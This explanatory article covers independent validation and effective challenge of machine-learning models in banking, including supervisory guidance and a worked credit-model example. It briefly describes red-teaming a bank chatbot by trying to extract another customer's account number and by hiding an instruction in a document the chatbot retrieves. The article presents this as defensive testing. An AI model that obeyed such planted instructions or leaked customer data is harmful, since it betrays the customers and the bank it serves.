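# Independent validation and effective challenge of machine-learning models

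## Models, validation and the meaning of "effective challenge"

Model validation is the examination of a quantitative model, usually by people who did not build it, to establish whether it is fit for its intended use. Most of the vocabulary comes from banking because US bank supervisors have published guidance on validation for more than a quarter of a century. A hospital that buys software to flag deteriorating patients has much the same need for validation. Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for expert, objective criticism that is strong enough to get a model changed.

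### Models and model risk

A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, scores, decisions or other output. For fifteen years, American bankers worked with a slightly narrower definition, which required the output to be quantitative. It comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks. The guidance divided a model into an input component (data and assumptions), a processing component (the calculation) and a reporting component that puts the result in a form managers can use. Any of these can go wrong while the others are sound. Even when the calculation is correct, people can misread the result. The OCC observed in *Model Validation* (2000) that decision makers often take a model's risk estimate for the worst that could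 happen, when quite plausible events could cost the bank more.

Model risk is the harm that can follow from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Wrong use is easy to overlook. A bank might build an accurate model of default among salaried borrowers, then lose money by applying it to the self-employed, even though the code contains no mistakes. Risk also builds up across models. If five models share an assumption about house prices and that assumption is wrong, all five can fail together.

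### One credit model, from proposal to retirement

A hypothetical case shows who does what at the stages set out in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply from 1 May 2027.

A bank's personal-lending department wants a model that estimates the chance that an applicant will default within a year. The head of the department becomes the model owner, who is answerable for the model's performance and use. The owner writes down what the model is for, which applicants it covers and how loan officers will use the score. The model then goes into the bank's inventory of models with a provisional tier, which reflects the model's importance and risk and determines how closely validators will examine it.

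Next, developers assemble several years of past loans, choose the inputs, fit the model, test it on loans they held back, and document the work well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to follow.

The validator, who did not build the model, first assesses its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions suit the purpose. For example, the developers may have used only loans that the bank granted, so the model was not trained on applicants whom loan officers refused. The validator also does outcomes analysis, comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults, and records each fault or limitation as a finding, usually with a severity and a deadline. A committee of senior managers reads the findings and decides whether to approve the model. Under OSFI's guideline, the committee may approve a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating measures or a stated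 justification.

Technology staff then connect the model to the lending system and check that the live data match the data the developers used. Loan officers start to rely on the score but sometimes overrule it. These overrides are worth counting because the Federal Reserve and OCC regarded a high rate of them as often a sign that a model needs revision.

From here on the owner's staff monitor the model by regularly checking it against set thresholds, such as a default rate more than one percentage point above the forecast. The validator revalidates the model after a breach, after a material change to the model, or on a scheduled date. The American agencies class monitoring as part of validation, but it helps to keep the two terms separate because the people who do the monthly monitoring are often not the people who gave the independent opinion.

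Internal auditors, by contrast, examine how the bank handles its models. They check whether validation took place on time, whether the validators were competent, and whether anyone followed up on the findings. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted auditors to establish whether validators have "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies".

After six years the bank replaces the model. The model's owner warns everyone who depends on it, keeps the old version and its documentation for a time as a fallback or benchmark, and checks for downstream effects. For example, another model that calculates the bank's capital may have used the old scores as an input.

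The OCC's handbook for its examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), sorted these people into "three lines of defense". Owners, developers and users form the first line, since their work creates the risk. Independent risk managers, including validators, form the second. Internal audit, the third, tests the second line's validation and gives the board of directors its own assurance. The OCC has since withdrawn the handbook, but the scheme has always applied beyond banks and models. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' professional body, reissued the general version in July 2026 among its *Statements of Position*. To keep the lines separate, the institute asks for safeguards wherever a head of audit takes on second-line duties, and in 2011 the American agencies said that auditors who had helped validate models should not take part in auditing the whole framework.

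### From the 2000 bulletin to the 2026 guidance

The OCC issued *Model Validation* on 30 May 2000. Its examiners had seen banks seriously damage their profits and reputations by relying on wrong prices or reading too much into a model's results, and had seen many more escape large losses only by luck. The bulletin named three procedures: independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events. The later guidance keeps all three under other names. The OCC also wanted validators to be "as independent as possible" from the builders, to guard against deliberate manipulation as well as honest error. A modest change to an assumption about future interest-rate volatility can hide a trading loss or a breached risk limit, and senior managers are unlikely to notice. In *Model Governance* (2005), another supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance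 Corporation (FDIC), still called the bulletin the primary source of formal guidance on the subject.

On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the earlier guidance with joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), validation stayed at the core, but the scope widened to include the development, use and governance of models. "Effective challenge" became a guiding principle. The FDIC adopted the text in June 2017.

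All three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is shorter and less demanding. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that stem from poor management of model risk. A model must now be "complex", which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no theory behind it. The guidance also limits model risk to "adverse financial consequences". On a literal reading, a credit model's wrongful refusal of a sound applicant counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs somebody money. The 2011 wording was broader, but the harms it listed were also harms to the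 bank.

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The invented credit model is therefore in scope, but a chatbot that explains the refusal to the applicant is not. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on model risk management and independent challenge. Newsroom America described the document as a resource for examiners that places no new expectations on banks.

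### Effective challenge as a chain

The agencies' 2011 and 2026 definitions of effective challenge look similar. The 2011 definition is "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limits and "produce appropriate changes". The 2026 definition is critical analysis by "objective experts" who evaluate model risk and "effect appropriate changes" from development through to monitoring. Under both definitions, criticism must lead to changes when they are needed.

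They differ more in their ingredients. The 2011 list is incentives, competence and influence:

- Incentives are a validator's reasons to look hard and speak up. The agencies thought them stronger when challenge stands further from development, and when pay and workplace culture reward criticism.
- Competence is technical knowledge and modelling skill, together with familiarity with the business that uses the model.
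- Influence is the power to get something done about a fault. It comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the backing of senior managers, and the best evidence of it is a record of models that changed because a validator objected.

The 2026 list keeps expertise and influence but replaces incentives with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". It no longer mentions pay or culture. This loses useful detail, because independence was only one way the 2011 agencies hoped to give validators good incentives. A validator can report to a separate manager and still learn that unwelcome findings may harm their career.

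One way to see why no ingredient can stand in for another is to treat them as links in a chain:

*chance that the bank fixes a fault = chance that someone finds it × chance that the finder reports it × chance that managers act on the report*

The formula is an aid to thinking and is not part of the guidance. Competence mostly affects the first term, incentives the second and influence the third. Incentives also affect the first term, because a validator with no reason to look hard finds less.

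Suppose a model has 100 faults and a highly skilled validation team finds 80 of them. The team reports half of what it finds, perhaps because the developers are friends or the launch date is close, and managers act on half of what it reports. The bank then fixes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the faults, or 20. If the bank hired enough experts to find every fault, the total would rise only to 25. Raising the reporting rate by the same twenty percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.7, would bring the total to 28, because the three rates are multiplied and an extra point therefore adds most when it goes to the lowest rate.

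The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to decide who should validate. Moving validators away from developers may make them more willing to report faults but leave them knowing less about the model. If the probability of reporting a fault once found rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the probability of finding it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the bank fixes 24 faults instead of 20. If the probability of finding it falls to 0.4, the bank fixes only 16. Evidence is needed to determine which case is closer to the truth.

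The formula leaves a good deal out. Developers fix some faults after a conversation, without a report. Faults differ in severity, so fixing twenty trivial ones may be worth less than fixing one serious one. The links also affect each other, because a validator whose reports managers keep ignoring will probably stop looking so hard for faults.

### What machine learning adds

The OCC's 2021 handbook described machine learning as a method that "optimizes automatically through experience and with limited or no human intervention". For an older credit scorecard, a statistician chose perhaps a dozen inputs, each for a reason that a validator could dispute. A machine-learning model might pick up that people who apply at three in the morning default more often, a relation that nobody proposed and that may hold only for the years in the data. OSFI warns that such models easily reproduce unwarranted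 relationships and preserve them in their output. In 2011 the American agencies wanted the judgments behind a model's design to be consistent with published research, which is hard to show for a relation that no researcher has suggested. By 2026 they accepted that for some models it may be more practical to measure how the model reaches its results, or to compare it with other models.

Having more inputs also makes a model harder to validate. Validators look for unexpected interactions by varying several inputs at once. A patient person can work through the 66 pairs that 12 inputs make, but 500 inputs make 124,750 pairs.

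In 2000 the OCC thought it useful for banks to change models only periodically, and only after independent review. A bank that retrains its credit model every week cannot easily follow that practice, and some models update their parameters automatically. The version in use may therefore no longer be the one the validator examined.

Finally, many banks buy their models, and a supplier may withhold the code, the data or the method. In 2000 the OCC rejected the argument that a product with many customers must work, because banks that validated purchased models properly often found material errors in the processing. A supplier's secrecy makes such faults harder to find, and the people who could fix them are outside the bank's authority.

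There are four main views on who should validate a model. On the first, a separate team inside the organisation should do it, because it can know the model well without sharing the builders' stake in the result. On the second, the rigour of the review matters most, so the job should go to whoever will do it most thoroughly, wherever they work. On the third, the validator should come from another organisation, such as an audit firm or a research institute, because all employees have an interest in the model's success. On the fourth, the state should do it, because its examiners can demand access and compel changes that a private reviewer can only recommend.

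## How a validator examines a machine-learning model

The work of validation is much the same whoever does it. Take again the bank that wants to predict whether a borrower will default within a year. Suppose its developers have built a boosted-tree model, which adds together several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. They give the validator the code, the documentation, the training data and 10,000 recent loans that they did not use in training. The model predicts 500 defaults among these loans, and 500 borrowers did default. (All the figures for this bank are made up.)

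### Purpose, data and code

The validator starts with the statement of intended use, because it determines which later tests matter. If loan officers will only use the score to decide whose application to read first, the order of applicants matters, but the exact percentages hardly matter. If the bank will also use the score to set interest rates, the percentages must be accurate. Talking to the loan officers at this stage can reveal planned uses that the developers never considered, though not uses that someone thinks of later.

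Intended use also helps to set the tier. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve bases a model's "materiality" on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than keep it on the inventory, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to a model's tier. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Mistakes in tiering are hard to catch later because a model in a low tier does not undergo the tests that would show it belonged in a higher one.

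The validator next examines the data. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, describe routine checks for missing values, impossible values such as a negative credit score, inconsistent formats, and outliers, which may be typing errors or people with very high incomes. It is harder to check whether the training data resemble the applicants the bank will score. If self-employed people took out 1% of the training loans but now make up 5% of borrowers, the model has had few examples of them to learn from. Comparing the two datasets one column at a time will reveal this, but it will miss a shortage of young self-employed borrowers if the totals for young people and for the self-employed both look right. No comparison can show whether applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

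Leakage occurs when the training data contain information that would not exist at the time of the decision. Suppose a model that predicts default uses the number of calls a customer has had from the bank's collections staff. For past borrowers, the database includes calls that staff made after the customer stopped paying, but a new applicant has had none. The model will perform very well in testing and then fail in use, because its best input is a consequence of default.

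To find leakage, the validator checks when the bank first knew each input's value and compares that date with the date of the lending decision. An input that separates defaulters from everyone else almost perfectly is suspect. It is also a problem if a customer has one loan in the training data and another in the test data, because the model can then do well by recognising the customer. These checks depend on accurate dates, and many databases overwrite old values. A weak leak is also hard to spot because it may improve the results only slightly and look like good modelling.

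The validator then tries to rebuild the model from the documentation alone. If the rebuilt version gives different predictions, the documentation probably omits a step, such as dropping all loans under $1,000. Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend rebuilding the model on different samples of the data and with different random starting points. If performance varies widely between rebuilds, the developers' version may have performed well partly by luck. Replication will not expose a mistake that the developers documented faithfully. If they defined default as six missed payments when the bank's policy says three, the validator's copy will contain the same error.

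A bank can introduce errors when it installs a sound model in its lending system. To find them, the validator runs the same few hundred applications through the documented model and the live code and compares the scores. A difference might reveal, for instance, that the live system supplies monthly income where the model expects annual income. The sample should include unusual cases, such as an applicant with no recorded income, because the code may handle them separately from ordinary cases. Matching scores establish only that the bank installed the model it intended to. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC also called for controls to ensure that only approved people could alter the code and that the bank logged every change.

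### Predictions against outcomes

A validator builds challenger models to test whether the bank needs a boosted tree at all. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing the model with both simpler and more complex alternatives. These comparisons show how much accuracy the developers gave up by not using a more complex model and how much they gained over a simpler one. Here the simpler challenger might use a dozen inputs and logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind older credit scorecards.

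Comparing them requires a measure of discrimination, meaning a model's ability to rank risky borrowers above safe ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. The bank's 500 defaulters and 9,500 non-defaulters make 4.75 million pairs. If the model puts 3.8 million of them in the right order, its AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.50 for random ranking.

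Suppose the logistic regression scores 0.79. With only 500 defaulters, chance can easily move an AUC by 0.01, though the difference between two models tested on the same loans usually varies less. The validator may reasonably ask whether such a small gain justifies a model that is much harder to understand. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that disagreement with a challenger does not prove the main model wrong, and that close agreement can give false comfort. Two models trained on the same unrepresentative loans will tend to make the same mistakes.

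AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the developers halved every prediction, the AUC would stay at 0.80, but the number of expected defaults would fall from 500 to 250. So the validator also has to test calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Over the whole portfolio, the bank's model predicted 500 defaults and 500 occurred. A model that gave every applicant a 5% risk would also match that total, but it would be useless for choosing between applicants.

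To make a calibration plot, the validator sorts the loans by predicted risk, divides them into perhaps ten bands and compares predictions with outcomes in each. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, but when defaults are rare, a model can score low without distinguishing between loans. If 5% of loans default, predicting 5% for every loan scores 0.0475, so a score of 0.045 is only slightly better.

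The age of the test loans also matters. Developers often set aside a random share of their loans for testing and train the model on the rest. This is a good test of whether the model has memorised its training data, but the Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept it as a substitute for back-testing, which uses outcomes from a different period. The bank's 10,000 loans are more recent than the training data, so they provide a back-test. They still cover only one set of economic conditions, and drift after launch has to be checked through monitoring.

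None of these tests would reveal the model's most serious fault. Self-employed borrowers took out 500 of the 10,000 loans. The model's mean prediction for them is 4%, which implies 20 defaults, but 45 of them defaulted. Some difference is to be expected by chance. If each of the 500 had a 4% risk and they defaulted independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults would be

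√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4

The z-score, the gap measured in standard deviations, is (45 − 20) / 4.4 ≈ 5.7. Luck alone would produce 45 or more defaults less than once in a million such tests.

| Loans | Number | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 20 | 45 | 4.4 | +5.7 |
| All others | 9,500 | 480 | 455 | 21.3 | −1.2 |
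| Whole portfolio | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 21.8 | 0 |

The overall test misses the fault because the model overestimates defaults among the other 9,500 borrowers by exactly 25, an error well within the range of chance for so many loans. Real errors seldom cancel exactly, but this pattern is fairly common because developers generally fit a model so that total predicted defaults roughly match the total in the training data. A model that understates the risk of one group then has to overstate the risk of others.

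The z-score assumes that defaults are independent, but borrowers in one line of work may all suffer from the same slump. If the defaults of any two self-employed borrowers had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation would rise to about 10.7 and the z-score would fall to 2.3. The result would still be worth investigating, but it would no longer be a one-in-a-million event. Testing many segments also produces false alarms. A validator who tests 100 should expect four or five to miss by more than two standard deviations by chance.

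The bank has lent $10 million to the segment and loses half of each loan that defaults. At the predicted default rate of 4%, the expected loss is $10 million × 0.04 × 0.5 = $200,000. At the observed rate of 9%, it is $450,000. If the bank set its interest rates to cover the smaller loss, it is $250,000 short.

Choosing the segments is partly guesswork. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest dividing loans by obvious variables such as loan type and credit score, and also using clustering software to group similar borrowers without defining the groups in advance. They then check the model's errors on training loans from a weak segment. Large errors there too suggest that the model is too simple or lacks a useful input, while small ones suggest that it has fitted noise in the training data. Segment tests have little power in small groups. With 50 self-employed borrowers and the same default rates, the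 model would predict two defaults and the validator would see four or five, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Inputs, explanations and fairness

To test robustness, the validator changes the inputs slightly and checks how much the predictions change. Decision trees split borrowers at thresholds, so an applicant who earns $39,990 may get a noticeably different score from one who earns $40,010. The validator might alter every income by 1% and count how many decisions switch between approval and refusal. Sudjianto and Zhang add a test in which the validator changes something irrelevant, such as the formatting of the application, and checks that the prediction stays the same. The validator should also test extreme values. An ordinary boosted tree's predictions stop changing once an input exceeds the largest value in its training data, so it may give similar predictions for debts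 of $500,000 and $5 million.

These tests detect models that have fitted noise. Passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that predicted 4% for every self-employed borrower would be stable and still wrong. Changing one input at a time can also create applicants who could not exist, such as someone whose income doubles while their debt-to-income ratio stays the same.

Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend measuring the uncertainty of individual predictions. One method is split conformal prediction. Suppose the bank has a second model that predicts how many dollars it will lose on each default. The validator sets aside some past defaults, records how far the model's predictions missed, and uses those errors to put a range around each new prediction, wide enough to contain the true loss 90% of the time. But the 90% is an average over all defaults, so the ranges could miss the true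 loss for every borrower in a segment that makes up 5% of the total, as long as they contained it for about 95% of the rest.

Validators also use explanation methods to check whether a model gets good results for bad reasons. Two popular methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction, and attributes part of it to each input. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for cases similar to the applicant's. These methods can reveal a leaked input that dominates the predictions, or an absurd relation such as predicted risk that falls as missed payments rise. American lenders also have a legal reason to explain their models' predictions, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

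Both methods are approximations, as Sudjianto and Zhang stress, and may misdescribe the model. When two inputs move together, such as income and loan size, the division of credit between them can be fairly arbitrary. Sudjianto and Zhang prefer models with a structure that people can read directly. One such structure is

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where g₀ is an average, each gⱼ is the effect of one input, and each gⱼₖ is the joint effect of a pair. The validator can plot every term and argue about it. That removes the problem of unfaithful explanations but not the need for outside knowledge. A plot showing that self-employment has almost no effect on predicted risk looks harmless to anyone who does not know that it should have one.

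Fairness testing applies the same calculations as segment testing to groups such as men and women or different ethnic groups. The validator compares approval rates, calibration and errors between groups. Removing the group label from the inputs does not guarantee fairness, because a postcode can carry much of the same information.

Reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A would default, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The bank refuses 100 people in A and 200 in B, and half of those refused in each group would have defaulted. A refusal is therefore equally reliable in both groups, and the bank catches half the defaulters in each. Yet it wrongly refuses 50 of the 900 applicants in A who would have repaid (5.6%), and 100 of the 800 in B (12.5%). When default rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all of these measures. A validator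 can report the figures, but which inequality is acceptable is a legal and ethical question. The bank may also lack the data to calculate them, because it does not record applicants' ethnicity or because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### The report

In the report, the validator lists the tests, their results, the findings and anything that could not be tested, then recommends approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved. They advised banks to reject a model if its deficiencies could not be fixed within its basic framework. The 2026 guidance allows for urgent cases in which a bank uses a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

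A validator's recommendation depends on the consequences of a model's errors as well as their number. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British safety principle. On 246 test images, the model correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration, a serious defect. It labelled 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as sound.

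A model that labels 60 images correctly may still mislabel others. Di Francesco and colleagues began by assuming that the four possible labels were equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each label. Three of those four count as errors, so the expected error rate for lack of penetration is 3 in 64, or nearly 5%. The researchers then assigned costs, including £350 for an inspector to examine an image, £1,000 to repair a crack, and far more if a defective weld fails.

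Di Francesco and colleagues compared an inspector who examines every weld, a model that works alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector sees only the welds that the model labels as cracked or lacking penetration. The best choice depends on the proportion of welds that are sound. If cracks were the only defect, the hybrid would be preferable only when more than 87.2% of welds had no defect. The comparison assumes that the inspector never makes mistakes, which the researchers call unrealistic, but this sets the hardest standard for the model to beat. The hybrid can still miss defects, because the inspector never sees a cracked weld that the model labels as sound.

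For the credit model, the validator would report 45 defaults against 20, the z-score with its assumption of independence, and the $250,000. This finding should come first in the report, because a busy committee may never discuss it if it is listed among minor findings such as a missing signature or an out-of-date diagram. What the committee should do about the segment depends on the remedies available to the bank.

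### What changes for generative models

The OCC's framework for examiners covers the generative models that the 2026 guidance leaves out. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the usual principles may still be instructive, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change quickly and do not always give the same output. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo, describe the tests in much more detail in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025). They wrote for the 2011 guidance, but most of their methods do not depend on it.

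Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that explains refusals to applicants. The software retrieves relevant passages from the bank's policies and the applicant's file, and a language model then uses them to write an answer. Each of the default model's predictions can eventually be checked against whether the borrower defaulted, but a question to the chatbot has many acceptable answers. An unacceptable answer can be false, incomplete, irrelevant or rude.

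Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore grade such systems on several dimensions. Faithfulness is the share of statements in the answer that the retrieved passages support. Answer relevance is how well the answer fits the question, and context relevance is how well the passages fit the question. Separate grades help to locate a fault, which is in the search if the passages are irrelevant and more likely in the language model if the passages are right but the answer is wrong. An answer with a high faithfulness grade can still be false, for example if the chatbot accurately repeats a policy that the bank has since abandoned.

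The validator also needs a set of test questions. Customers' questions do not come with columns such as loan type, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest converting text into numbers that represent its meaning, grouping similar texts and sampling from every group. The validator can then look for groups with poor answers, as with the self-employed borrowers. Leakage is a risk here too, because a language model may have been trained on a public test and its answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to check the integrity of such large training data. Private questions written for the bank's own purpose are safer, but they still omit anything their writers did not think to ask.

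Human graders are expensive and may disagree, so validators increasingly use another language model to grade a model's answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues insist on checking such a grader against human judgment to establish its margin of error. Suppose the grader marks 120 of 2,000 answers as unfaithful. People reread all 120 and confirm 90. They also reread 300 of the 1,880 answers that passed and find 6 unfaithful ones, or 2%, which suggests about 38 among all those that passed. The estimated total is then about 128 unfaithful answers, or 6.4%.

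That is close to the grader's own figure of 6%, but only because its false alarms nearly offset the roughly three in ten bad answers it missed. This estimate is rough, because 6 cases in 300 are consistent with anywhere from about 14 to 80 missed faults. A grader from the same family as the chatbot may also overlook the same kinds of errors, and only the human sample would reveal that.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe several automated checks for hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or nonsensical. In one, a model trained to recognise contradictions compares each part of the answer with the source. In another, the system answers the same question repeatedly, and the validator treats inconsistency as a warning. In a third, a language model picks out the key facts in an answer, turns them into questions and answers those separately. The repetition test is useful when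 no source document exists, but it will miss an error that the system makes every time.

Random variation also complicates replication. The validator can record the settings that control randomness, including the random seed, and try to reproduce an answer exactly. When that is impossible, the validator can run the same question many times and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies. Detecting rare failures takes many runs, because even 300 answers to one question without a failure establish, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To test robustness, the validator replaces words with synonyms, adds spelling mistakes or changes the order of the retrieved passages, and checks whether the answer still means the same thing.

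Explanation methods help less than they do for the credit model. SHAP and LIME can assign importance to individual words, but they need considerable computing power and reveal little about how the meaning of a question led to the answer. Tracing each statement to a source passage is more practical. A simpler challenger is also worth trying. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest testing whether software that copies out a document's key sentences could replace a system that writes a new summary. For refusals, a fixed letter with the correct reasons filled in might do most of what the chatbot does.

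In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the chatbot misbehave. They might try to get it to reveal another customer's account number, or hide an instruction in a document that the chatbot will later retrieve. Pattern-matching software can search the replies for card numbers and other personal details in standard formats, but it will miss a secret that the chatbot paraphrases. Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't estimate how often customers will encounter it, because the testers choose questions that are likely to cause failures. If they find no failures in a week, the chatbot may be safe, or the testers may not have thought of an attack that would work.

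## The case for a separate validation team inside the organisation

Many of these tests require things a bank keeps to itself, such as its code, its raw loan records and help from someone who knows what each database column means. An employee can often get all of them within a day, which is a large part of the case for a permanent internal team of validators who neither build nor use models. Bank supervisors, the main advocates of such teams, argue that a good team knows the business, can see everything and gains nothing from a model's approval.

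The leaked input in the default model is the number of calls from collections staff. An outside reviewer would see nothing odd in the column's name, but a validator who reviewed the bank's collections model last year already knows that staff start to log calls only after a missed payment. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that outside reviewers could bring extra knowledge, but told banks to weigh that benefit against the cost and the time outsiders need to understand internal data and systems.

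A permanent team also sees many models, so it is well placed to notice when several rest on the same assumption. The team is also still there two years later, when enough borrowers have defaulted or repaid to show whether its opinion of a model was right. By then a consultant has probably moved on to another client.

### Why builders and users make weak critics

SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, says that the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. Developers have a stake because rejection can waste months of their work. The agencies still considered developers an important source of information, and objected only to treating their account as objective or as the sole basis for a judgment.

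Users suffer when a model is wrong, and the agencies accepted that this makes them better critics up to a point. Loan officers want a model that reflects economic reality, and a manager who dislikes a result may force the developers to justify an assumption. But users have little reason to complain if a model barely affects their own results or if they expect the correction to hurt their department. They also concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their measured performance or pay, and are less likely to object to errors in their favour.

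An invented example shows the damage this last habit can do. Suppose the default model overstates expected losses by $100,000 in each of ten borrower segments and understates them by the same amount in each of ten others, so the bank's total forecast is correct. Loan officers notice the overstatements, which lose them good customers, and persuade the developers to correct six. They raise only one of the understatements, because these let them lend more. Four overstatements and nine understatements remain. Each correction was right, and the model now has 13 faults instead of 20, but the bank's forecast of its total losses is $500,000 too low.

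The agencies added that users may think a model is low-risk simply because its results look favourable to the bank. Almost any credit model's results look good during an economic boom.

Validators with no stake in a model's approval still need a reason to examine it closely. The agencies therefore suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they are. The agencies did not explain how to measure these qualities, and the easy measures create bad incentives. Validators rewarded for each model they finish will hurry their reviews, and those rewarded for each finding will report many trivial problems, such as missing signatures. A better but expensive method would be to have a second validator repeat a sample of reviews and see what the first one missed.

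Validators also needed authority to take their findings to more senior people, and risk-control staff needed authority to restrict a model's use. Those staff could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation.

The agencies gave banks some latitude in how they organised validation. They wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers and users could do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own. The guidance rested on supervisory and industry experience and contained no data on whether separate teams find more faults. SR 26-2 has since replaced it in the United States.

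### The UK's rules on structure

British supervisors are firmer about structure. *SS1/23* (2023), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect on 17 May 2024. The PRA still listed the original text as current in January 2026. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A model that understates risk lets the bank hold less capital, so the whole firm can gain from an error.

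Under Principle 4.1 of the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, the validation function should operate independently of model development and model owners. Firms with approved capital models have to demonstrate this through separate reporting lines, with validators answering to one chain of managers and developers and owners to another. This requirement covers every firm within the statement's scope, because the statement applies only to firms with that approval. The PRA expects separate lines across the whole framework for managing model risk, so a bank cannot separate the two groups for its capital models alone.

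The PRA also expects validators to have enough standing to challenge effectively, and access to the board or its committees so they can raise concerns promptly. That access is most useful when validators need to challenge their own boss. If the boss wants to launch the default model before anyone has dealt with the self-employed segment, they can take the matter to the directors.

Principle 4.2 requires an independent review of every model's inputs, calculations, reports, underlying theory and suitability for its intended use. Reviewers judge the quality of the developers' evidence and run further tests where necessary. The depth of the review depends on the model's tier. For an important model, reading the developers' report and finding it well argued is probably not enough.

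### Where other supervisors differ

Canada's OSFI and the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) also require independent validation. The CBUAE's *Independent Validation*, one section of its standards for managing models, is stricter than the Canadian guideline about who may do the work. The main differences are these:

| Supervisor | Validators' reporting line | Use of outsiders | Who approves a model |
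|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2011–2026 (Federal Reserve and OCC) | Separate lines can support independence, but outcomes count | Allowed, if someone inside can evaluate the work | No named approver; risk-control staff can restrict use |
| UK (PRA) | Separate from developers and owners | The board stays responsible; a subsidiary may use its parent's validation | A committee or individual, on the validators' recommendation |
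| Canada (OSFI) | Independent of development, with no separate line specified | Allowed, if the third party is objective | A unit, individual or committee, at a level that depends on the model's risk |
| UAE (CBUAE) | Never to the business lines | Allowed, but the bank owns the report | Not specified in the section on validation |

OSFI gives institutions the most freedom to combine roles. A model's owner may also be its developer or its user, and a reviewer's duties may include advising both on what the model is suitable for. Such advice can prevent mistakes, but a reviewer who has helped to shape a model may find it awkward to criticise it later. According to *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* (Austin and Ariganello, 2026), OSFI released the guideline on 11 September 2025 to replace one from 2017. The older version was for deposit-taking institutions, but the new one will apply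 to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

The CBUAE lets developers take part in the assessment only after the validators have produced their observations, and then mainly to fix the faults. Validators may consult the business lines but must reach their conclusion independently of those lines' interests. Because a consultancy may sell both model development methods and validation, the CBUAE also bars a firm from validating a model whose method it supplied. If a bank has its own validators, they must oversee any outside validators. If it has none, another control function, separate from the model owner, must own the outside validators' reports.

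A ban on reporting to the business lines does not ensure that validators are independent of developers. Many banks build their credit models in the risk department, so both groups could have the same boss without either reporting to the lenders. The CBUAE would still want proof that the validators are at arm's length. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, which covers the capital models of large euro-area banks, accepts two units under different senior managers, two units under the same senior manager, or separate staff within one unit. It expects more safeguards where the separation is weaker, and does not consider separate staff within one unit enough for the most systemically important banks.

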